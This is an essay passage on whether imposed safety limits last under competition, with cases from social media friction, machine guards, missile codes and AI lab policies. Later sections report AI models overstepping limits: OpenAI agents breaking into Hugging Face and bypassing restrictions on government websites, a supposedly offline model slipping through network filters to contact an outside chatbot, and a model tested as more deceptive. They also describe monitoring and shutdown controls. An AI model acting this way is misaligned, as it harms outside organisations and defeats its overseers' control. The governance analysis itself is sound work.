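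He doubted that campaigns for a better safety culture could end the drift, because they work only while they keep pushing against it. He had more hope for finding the edge of safety and making it visible to the people near it. For the agent's cap, this could mean showing managers the total increase since the cap began alongside the latest 5 per cent. The theory is hard to test because one can always find a series of small compromises after an accident, while organisations that made similar compromises and had no accident are rarely investigated.

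### When keeping a limit pays

Competition can also reward firms that keep their limits. If customers will pay enough extra for an agent that cannot act faster than people can check it, a firm that removes the cap loses business. Insurers can charge uncapped firms more, and courts can make them pay for the damage. In the five-firm example, any combination of these worth more than 1 unit makes keeping the cap the better choice.

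*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may be fined or lose reputation. Better safety training therefore lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take sales from its rivals. As a result, the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because it cannot charge the firms for all the benefit they receive.

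The result shows that competition does not always work against safety, but it applies only partly to rate limits. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors and assumes that extra safety training does not make the product less useful. A rate limit usually does make an agent less useful, at least to a director who wants a large number of files quickly.

The market protects a limit only if customers or insurers can tell whether it is still there, or courts can trace the harm to the firm that removed it. The firm's losses must also come soon enough and be large enough to outweigh what it gains from removing the limit. Customers of AI agents often lack that information. The AI Agent Index found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no public information about outside testing for 23. It also found that when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent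 and a third deploys it, no single company bears clear responsibility.

Harm is often hard to trace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and many AI harms fall on people who are not the companies' customers. The report adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

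Delay weakens the courts in particular. Torreggiani and colleagues point out that juries did not reach landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young people until 2026, although internal documents indicate that social media companies knew of the harm. Suppose a firm discounts future costs by 15 per cent a year. Damages of 3 units due in one year count as 2.6 units today, enough to stop the firm removing its cap in the five-firm example. If the case takes ten years, the same damages count as only 0.74 units, and the firm removes the cap.

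Insurers can act before an accident, but they compete with one another, so an insurer that insists on a rate limit may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Rasmussen reported that during the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralised both the underwriters who insured ships and the national authorities that oversaw them.

The case for relying on customers, insurers and courts is therefore strongest when mistakes are frequent and visible and the firm can afford to pay for them, as with the travel agency's chatbot, and weakest for rare disasters. A firm worth 5 units can pay at most 5, even if it causes 1,000 units of harm, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to keep its cap than if it could cause only 5 units of harm.

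## What happened to imposed limits outside AI

Economic models can explain why a holder might remove a limit, but not how often holders do. Few real limits have a public record of who changed them and why. Three social media companies have published figures on theirs, German accident insurers have surveyed factories about theirs, and a former missile officer and the US Air Force have publicly contradicted each other about nuclear launch codes. These limits applied to people rather than AI agents, but somebody could have removed each of them fairly easily.

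### Twitter's prompt before sharing

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter began showing users a comment box when they tried to retweet, or share, somebody else's post. Adding a comment turned the retweet into a "quote tweet". Users could leave the box empty and share the post anyway, so the prompt added only an extra tap and a moment's thought. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) notes that social networks call this kind of step "friction", and that it was a significant change for a company that had long tried to make sharing easy.

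Twitter alone decided whether to keep the prompt, which it hoped would slow the spread of false claims about the vote. Those claims mainly harmed voters and election officials.

Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 per cent and quote tweets rose by 26 per cent, while the two together fell by 20 per cent. These figures imply that quote tweets made up about 6 per cent of sharing beforehand. For every 94 retweets and 6 quote tweets before the change, there were about 72 and 8 after it. Only about two extra quote tweets replaced the 22 lost retweets, which suggests that people who didn't retweet mostly shared nothing. There was no control group, and the weeks around an election are unusual, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

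In November, Twitter kept the prompt for the time being because less sharing also slowed the spread of misleading posts. On 16 December it withdrew the prompt, saying people had added little context. Of the additional quote tweets, 45 per cent contained a single word and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters.

Twitter had switched from judging the prompt by how much it slowed sharing to judging it by the quality of the comments. Frischmann and Benesch sensibly regard friction as a means rather than an end. But a limit may serve several ends, and whoever controls it can argue for dropping it by citing any one it has failed to achieve.

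Twitter earned most of its revenue from advertising, so it probably didn't welcome a 20 per cent fall in sharing. But it never gave this as a reason for reversing its temporary change, and there were other reasons. BloombergQuint's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation* reports that both companies considered their temporary changes no longer necessary.

Twitter's reasons for reversing two other changes from that autumn are clearer. It had stopped recommending posts liked by people a user followed. This made no statistically significant difference to the amount of misinformation and kept many people from discovering new accounts, so Twitter brought the recommendations back. It had also required staff to add an explanation to each trending topic before it could appear in a user's personalised list. Users then reported far fewer problems with trends, but the list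 covered fewer topics and became less relevant to many people, so Twitter dropped the requirement.

### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook prepared 63 temporary measures for the same election, and its staff called them "break the glass" measures. Many slowed the spread of posts instead of deleting them. A "virality circuit breaker", for example, limited the spread of links to new or unknown websites. Rosen (2021), the company's vice-president of integrity, gives its account in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. Facebook wanted the measures for moments when a surge of activity might overwhelm the systems that normally enforced its rules.

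Removing these limits took little more than changing a setting. Facebook reduced the circuit breaker to 75 per cent of its strength on 1 December, 50 per cent on 3 December and 25 per cent on 8 December, then switched it off on 10 December. Counts of the measures it withdrew after the election range from 22 to at least 34. The figure of 22 is the highest that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) found in reports of an internal spreadsheet.

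The best evidence on their effect comes from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which tracked about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. It focused mainly on posts that fact-checkers had rated false and that people had reshared at least 100 times. Views of these posts fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, jumped the day after it, and then declined again. In December, as Facebook withdrew its measures, the number of widely shared false posts rose about tenfold.

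This is consistent with the measures having worked, but doesn't prove it. Views had been falling since July, long before the emergency measures began, and González-Bailón and colleagues attribute that earlier decline to stricter moderation in general. They couldn't run an experiment on the whole of Facebook. The academics among them asked the company for more details of the measures but didn't get them, even though some of their co-authors worked there. Their best argument is that one would expect false political posts to become more common as an election approaches, so a fall to almost nothing needs explaining.

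Accounts differ on why Facebook withdrew the measures. Rosen said it turned some off gradually as warning signs such as reported posts returned to normal, and left many in place until the new president's inauguration. Frances Haugen, a former employee who disclosed internal documents, said the company was putting growth ahead of safety. Deccan Herald reports that when employees asked at a meeting whether Facebook could keep a change that favoured authoritative news publishers, they were told the measures "were never supposed to be permanent". It adds that executives had weakened or vetoed other measures because these reduced use of the site, or because they feared the measures would hurt right-wing publishers most.

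These accounts are compatible. Concern about growth fits the argument about competition, but fear of a political backlash doesn't, since it would exist even if Facebook had no rivals. Calling the measures temporary also mattered, because the people who wanted to keep them then had to argue for an exception.

After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook restored several measures, but by April it had withdrawn most of them again. Rosen rejects the idea that the earlier withdrawals were to blame for the riot, and there is no way to test whether they were. Facebook kept a few measures, including one that stopped it from recommending political groups.

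### WhatsApp's cap on forwarding

WhatsApp, a messaging app that Facebook also owned, has been more persistent in limiting forwarding. Its users could once forward a message to as many as 256 chats at a time. In India, rumours about child abductions spread through the app and led to mob lynchings. Fortune (2019) describes a six-month trial in which WhatsApp allowed 20 chats at a time worldwide and only five in India. WhatsApp then extended the limit of five to everyone, according to a January 2019 update to its earlier announcement (WhatsApp, 2018).

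A WhatsApp group could have up to 256 members, so forwarding a message to 256 full groups at once could reach about 65,000 people, compared with about 1,300 for five full groups. Users can still forward the same message repeatedly, five chats at a time, so the cap slows mass forwarding but doesn't prevent it.

WhatsApp found that its early limits reduced forwarding by 25 per cent worldwide. In April 2020 it tightened the limit for messages that had already been forwarded many times, allowing users to send them to only one chat at a time. According to NDTV, a spokesperson claimed that the number of such messages then fell by 70 per cent. Both figures come from the company and measure messages, not false beliefs or attacks.

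Independent researchers were less optimistic about forwarding limits. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and tracked 784,000 different images. They then simulated a message spreading like a disease, with each person who saw it having some chance of passing it on. Low limits slowed the message by a factor of ten or more, but a very contagious one still reached nearly everyone in the network. The simulation covers only public groups, where strangers meet, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

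The slowdown could still be useful. In the simulation, there was a period when many people had seen a message but few had forwarded it, and de Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could disable forwarding of a harmful message during that time. As with delays for AI agents, somebody has to notice the problem and act, which is harder on WhatsApp because it can't read the encrypted messages.

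The cap was still in force in April 2022, when The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022) reported a limit of one group chat at a time for messages that people had forwarded many times. WhatsApp could have lifted the cap at any time, and the victims of the lynchings had no say. Rival apps such as Telegram let messages spread much more freely, so on a simple version of the argument about competition, we would expect WhatsApp to relax the cap.

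The company's explanation is that it wants to remain a private messaging service. It probably had other reasons too. Governments had asked it to change features that helped rumours spread, and encryption left it few other ways to respond. It also didn't sell advertising in chats at the time, so a fall in forwarding cost it much less than a similar fall in sharing would have cost Twitter.

### Guards on factory machines

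A guard on a metalworking machine is often a door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. European rules already required manufacturers to make guards hard to bypass, but in practice the machine's operator could often remove this limit with a screwdriver or a spare key.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for Germany's statutory accident insurers, is the main study of tampering with machine guards. It surveyed 940 people, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or specialists. On average, they put the share of guards out of action permanently or some of the time at nearly 37 per cent. The firms' own safety specialists put it at just under a third. Both figures are respondents' estimates rather than counts.

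Inspectors also filled in detailed questionnaires about 202 machines with bypassed guards. The tampering had taken 12 minutes on average, and in 90 per cent of cases someone could quickly undo it. About a quarter of the operators said it let them work faster or produce more. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing. About 9 per cent said they couldn't do the job otherwise, 8 per cent wanted to clear faults more efficiently and 7 per cent wanted to set the machine up faster.

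Some of these operators had good reason to bypass the guard. In 30 to 40 per cent of the cases where people had bypassed one for automatic running or for setting up, the machine offered no safe way to do the task. The designers had made the guard for normal production, but the operator also had to find out why a part kept jamming.

Competition probably played some part. In the larger survey, 43 per cent of the reasons given were about time, including 14 per cent that involved time or performance pressure. Firms tolerated the tampering on almost 60 per cent of the 202 machines, and in about 14 per cent of cases operators said the firm expected it.

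Most of the harm fell on the operators themselves, so this case doesn't fit well with the model in which people keep a limit if removing it would harm them. Perhaps the operators didn't think they were in much danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the risk from tampering at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who have done something a thousand times without an accident come to believe it's safe. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, though tampering didn't necessarily cause them all.

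DGUV, the umbrella body for the same insurers, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022 for a later survey, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. On average, respondents thought that people had tampered with 27 per cent of machines, 10 per cent of them permanently. The earlier survey asked about guards rather than machines and covered only metalworking, so comparing the two doesn't show that tampering has fallen since 2006. However, 57 per cent of respondents thought that it had become less common over the previous ten years, and 19 per cent thought that it had become more common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering.

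People seem to bypass the guards that get in the way most. In the later survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that people often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as doors. Fifteen per cent said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam and usually interfere less with the work.

Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. Where a superior had known of tampering, an estimated 33 per cent of machines had been tampered with, compared with 23 per cent where no superior had known. Some of that gap could arise because managers are more likely to notice tampering where there is more of it. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, concludes that managers are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

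### The disputed missile codes

In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted locks on America's Minuteman nuclear missiles so that crews couldn't launch them without a code from higher command. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the locks had been useless for years. By his account, Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. Blair recalled that crews had a checklist step for confirming that the panel showed only zeros. He thought commanders feared an unauthorised launch less than a code that might delay a genuine order in wartime. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him.

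The Air Force denies this. In January 2014 *Foreign Policy* reported that the Air Force had told Congress a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile.

Blair had worked with the equipment and remembered a specific instruction, but he was writing about thirty years later. The Air Force is better placed to know what its records show, but it has an obvious interest in denying the story. Without the original checklists or code records, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

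If Blair was right, McNamara's order for a lock wasn't enough to make it work, because Strategic Air Command controlled the setting. The motive would resemble extreme competitive pressure, since commanders feared losing a war to an enemy who struck first. Even then, launching a missile would have required several willing people, because two officers had to turn their keys together and a second crew normally had to agree.

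### Comparing the cases

| Limit | Who could remove it | Who bore the harm | What people measured or estimated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt | Twitter | Voters and election officials | 20% less sharing | Twitter withdrew it after about two months, saying it added little context |
| Facebook's emergency measures | Facebook's executives | Voters and the wider public | Views of widely shared false posts fell to almost zero, though the cause is uncertain | Facebook soon withdrew many that it had always called temporary; critics blame growth and politics |
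| WhatsApp's forwarding cap | WhatsApp | Victims of rumours | 25% fewer forwards | WhatsApp tightened it and still had it in 2022, probably because it cost little and governments wanted it |
| Machine guards | Operators, often with managers' knowledge | Mainly operators | About 37% of guards bypassed at least some of the time | Most stayed in use; operators bypassed many that slowed or blocked their work |
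| Missile codes | Strategic Air Command | Potentially everyone | Nothing | Blair says commanders neutralised the locks to avoid delay; the Air Force denies it |

The undisputed cases support the claim that whoever controls an imposed limit can remove it (step 4). Twitter and Facebook needed nobody's permission to remove theirs, and a machine operator needed only 12 minutes. The evidence for the claim about competition (step 5) is weaker. Time pressure in factories fits the claim, and so would Haugen's account of Facebook if it is accurate. But Twitter dropped one measure because it had no detectable effect, and WhatsApp kept its cap even though rivals were less strict.

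The pattern that fits best is that limits tend to be removed when they get in the way of something their holder wants to do, and to last when they hinder the holder little and somebody else wants them kept. Competition can make a limit burdensome, but so can a badly placed door. By this pattern, the director's cap of a hundred files an hour looks vulnerable even in an office with no competitors, because it would get in the way every working day.

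These cases can't show how often people remove limits in general. They are here because they are well documented or well known, and a limit that nobody touches seldom attracts a study or a news story. A selection with more stock exchange delays or constitutional term limits might have made imposed limits look much more durable.

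## What AI developers and governments have done with their own limits

AI developers and governments changed many of their own limits on AI in 2025 and 2026, and they usually gave reasons. These changes test step 5, the claim that competition gives holders a reason to remove limits, more directly than forwarding caps or machine guards do. Most of the explanations come from the holders themselves, which weakens the evidence.

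### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the early versions defined levels of capability and the precautions each level would need. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's original wording was slightly softer. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

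A promise like this is a *commitment device*, an arrangement someone makes so that changing course later will be harmful to them or impossible. In this case the harm was mostly to Anthropic's reputation, since no outsider had to consent to a change.

Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on risk reports, outside review, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the industry. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that condition, a company in second place would never have to delay development, and in a close race few companies can be sure they are first.

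Anthropic publicly explained why it narrowed its AI safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. In a statement that Firstpost cites, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

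This is about as close to step 5 as a real case is likely to come, because a single holder removed its own limit and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic's argument concerns public safety rather than profit, and it might be right. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Anthropic goes further and claims that a lone pause could increase the risk. Whether it would depends on how much good a cautious company does by staying among the leaders, for example by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt. Outsiders can't easily check this, and the same argument would appeal to a company that simply wanted to keep up.

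Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any lab's safety promises. If they are right, Anthropic's decision has weakened this kind of commitment device for every other company too.

Anthropic has kept editing the policy. It issued four versions in the first 29 months, then went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in 134 days, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July 2026. These revisions show that the policy is easy to change, though the numbering doesn't show whether the later edits made it weaker or stronger. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a promise has to check which version contained it.

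### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI used to say it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that rule with one that allowed it to release more dangerous models if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system there without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

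These conditions are stricter than matching a rival, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's score 8, and a rival releases a similar system whose safeguards score 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 and still be more protective. If other careful companies had the same clause, they could all end up at 4 because of one company that had promised nothing. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet when the rival behaves worse, because another dangerous system adds less risk once one is widely available. The duty to announce the change may be the most useful of the three, since outsiders would at least know about it.

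The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on using the clause. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision to lower safeguards, but the decision doesn't need its approval to take effect.

It is unclear whether the clause will last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working out how to codify its new rules for training. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its obligations under Californian and EU law.

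The rewrite also seems to have come later than OpenAI intended. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's preparedness team applies the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists.

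### Europe's postponed rules

Governments have also loosened limits. The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

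The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards were late, that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and that firms would face unnecessary costs if they had to comply without either. These practical reasons fit Rasmussen's view that regulators develop detailed rules slowly. But the Commission also presented the amendment as part of a programme to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. Either motive would favour a delay, so the delay alone can't show which mattered more. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much better evidence that competitiveness was the main motive.

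The EU's Parliament and member states had the power to change the law, and took eight months to do so. Any harm from the delayed timetable falls mostly on the people the AI systems assess, few of whom will know that it changed.

The same amendment also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban followed an outcry in January over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

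### Users who stop approving each step

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command. A user can switch these prompts off and let the agent run without step-by-step approval. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

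Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving every action, they seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This can be sensible, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands learns little from the next one. But it protects only users who are watching, and an interruption can come too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

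The figures don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. Someone who stays for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, or may give the agent easier tasks. Like the operators of the German machines, these users removed a limit that got in their way every day. Competition between firms had little influence on that choice, except perhaps for users whose employers want faster work. The harm falls first on the users' own files and their employers' systems, though an agent with internet access can also affect strangers.

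### Amazon's controlled friction

Amazon, by contrast, added limits after its shopping site suffered several outages in early 2026, including one on 5 March that lasted nearly six hours. The Financial Times and Business Insider reported that Dave Treadwell, who ran the technology behind the site, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail systems. Engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal approval tool and pass stricter automated checks.

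An internal Amazon document had linked some of the trouble to changes that engineers made with AI assistance. Amazon disputed the extent of AI's role, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. The new rules are still relevant because they slowed down changes while AI was making code faster to produce. By contrast, the software company with the doubling target had dropped human approval for some changes.

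Amazon controlled the limit and was among those hurt most by its absence, along with shoppers and the merchants who sell on its site. Amazon loses money every minute its shop can't take orders, so it had its own reason to want the limit, even without pressure from a regulator.

Treadwell said the measures were temporary and would last 90 days while Amazon worked on more durable safeguards, some of which would use AI agents. They would have ended in June unless Amazon extended them. The case is good evidence of what makes a company add friction, but it provides little evidence of how long the company will keep it.

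### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI imposed more disruptive limits on itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

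OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks as its reasons. It also introduced closer monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

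A month later, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

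OpenAI responded with a broader pause, which lasted until 1 October and covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unauthorised ways on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

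The company also replaced the systems that had failed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules under which frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If someone had decided to intervene as soon as the alert was acknowledged in the September escape, this system would have ended the run before the nineteenth minute instead of nearly three hours in. A slow decision would still lose most of the time saved, because the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act.

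OpenAI designed Control Room so that models stop producing output if Control Room itself goes down. Most imposed limits disappear if nobody maintains them, but neglecting this one would make it stricter. The design protects against accidents better than against a change of mind, since OpenAI can still redesign the system.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in tests the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2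 Astra, in November.

### Whether the holder has to be hurt first

| Change | Holder | Trigger or stated reason | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Anthropic | Competitors moving ahead and a lack of regulation | Mainly the public |
| OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards | OpenAI's chief executive, whom the board can overrule | A rival's release of a dangerous system | Mainly the public |
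| The EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | Parliament and member states | Late standards and the cost of complying | People whom the systems assess |
| Users stop approving each step | Each user | Probably convenience and growing trust | Users, employers and sometimes strangers |
| Amazon requires more review | Amazon | Outages | Amazon, shoppers and merchants |
| OpenAI pauses training | OpenAI | A break-in, an escape and signs of dangerous capability | Hugging Face, other outside organisations and OpenAI |
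| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Poor results in safety tests | Users and outsiders, had OpenAI released it |

Holders may restore limits mainly after they have been hurt themselves. Amazon's case fits this pattern well, and OpenAI's pauses fit it partly. Hugging Face was the main victim in July, but OpenAI's agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, and the break-in led to a Senate investigation.

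The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, since it came from tests rather than an accident. The September escape also seems to have done little damage by itself. OpenAI was reacting to warnings in both cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Still, a company probably takes warnings more seriously when it has just had a public disaster, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done with the same test results a year earlier.

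Harm to outsiders did not always bring a quick public response. In June, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI itself may have found out late, in which case the delay shows poor monitoring more than indifference.

The better predictor may be whether the harm is recent and has identifiable victims. The EU banned nudification apps after people had found fake images of themselves online, but the same law delayed rules that would benefit unknown job applicants and borrowers. Anthropic gave up a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Seven cases can't establish a rule, especially since they were included because they attracted attention. If the pattern is real, though, limits meant to prevent rare disasters may be hard to keep, because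 there are no recent victims while the limits work.

### What the pauses say about competition

OpenAI paused training without Anthropic, which said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. This conflicts with the simplest version of step 5, in which a company gains by removing its limits whatever its rivals do. Such a company would not stop training while its rivals continued.

The pauses may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. Neither training pause lasted more than two weeks, and the August one applied only to some of the work. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of capacity loses less from a training pause if it can use some of the idle chips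 to serve paying customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so. OpenAI was also under political pressure. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Monitoring is harder to explain away because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory that monitors this work can do only 100/120, or about 83 per cent, as much of it as a rival with no monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI would not have accepted this cost if competition always decided the matter. But the cost also gives OpenAI a continuing reason to reduce the monitoring later, as memory of the break-in fades.

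In November OpenAI also let in outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. They might notice a weakened safeguard and make it more visible, but OpenAI invited them and presumably could end the arrangement.

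In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves once the risk of disaster is high enough. This could explain what OpenAI did, as it may have decided after the events of July that the risk to its own business was higher than it had thought. It would also explain why Anthropic, a similar company, behaved differently, since Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that would require a pause.

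Neither company wanted to hold back alone for long. Axios noted in August that neither was stopping, though all the leading developers had signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act together and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives. Anthropic had complained in February about the lack of regulation. One would expect this behavior from companies that would accept a limit on everyone but feared being the only one bound by it.

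So the evidence supports a weaker version of step 5. Competition did not stop OpenAI from imposing costly limits on itself for a few weeks, or from paying for monitoring after that. But it contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop a promise that could have required a pause of any length. An agreement among the companies could make longer pauses affordable, but it carries a legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

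## Limits built into physics, mathematics and hardware

OpenAI can relax its monitoring, and Anthropic has already rewritten its promise to pause, because each company controls the software or documents that set its limits. A limit might last longer if it were built into something harder to change, such as a length of cable, a slow calculation, the circuits of a chip or the knowledge a model gained in training. It would then be somewhat like the clerk's need for sleep, which is hard to remove because it is part of the body.

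### A delay made of cable

The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by sending them through thirty-eight miles of coiled cable, to protect ordinary investors from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within microseconds. Some orders on an exchange are hidden and follow the best price available on other exchanges. When that price changes, a fast trader can trade against a hidden order before the exchange has updated it. The delay gives IEX time to update the order first, as long as its own price data isn't delayed too.

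The Federal Register (2017) gives figures for a similar delay, of 350 microseconds, at a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). News of a price change takes at least 185 microseconds to travel between two data centres in New Jersey, and the exchange then needs up to 100 more to re-price its hidden orders. At those speeds, the orders are up to date after 285 microseconds. Without the delay, a trader's order that left at the same moment as the news would arrive after 185 microseconds, before the exchange had re-priced the hidden orders. With the delay, it arrives after 535 microseconds, when the new prices are already in place.

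IEX could have created the same delay much more cheaply with a simple software routine. Ohm and Frankle give several reasons why cable restricts its owner more effectively than software. IEX can't shorten the delay from a keyboard. Orders can reach the exchange only through the cable, so no software has to check that they have waited. An experienced outsider could check the delay by tracing the wiring in a few hours, or by timing test messages through the box. IEX could hide a second cable that bypassed the coil, but this would be much harder to build and easier to detect than a bypass in software.

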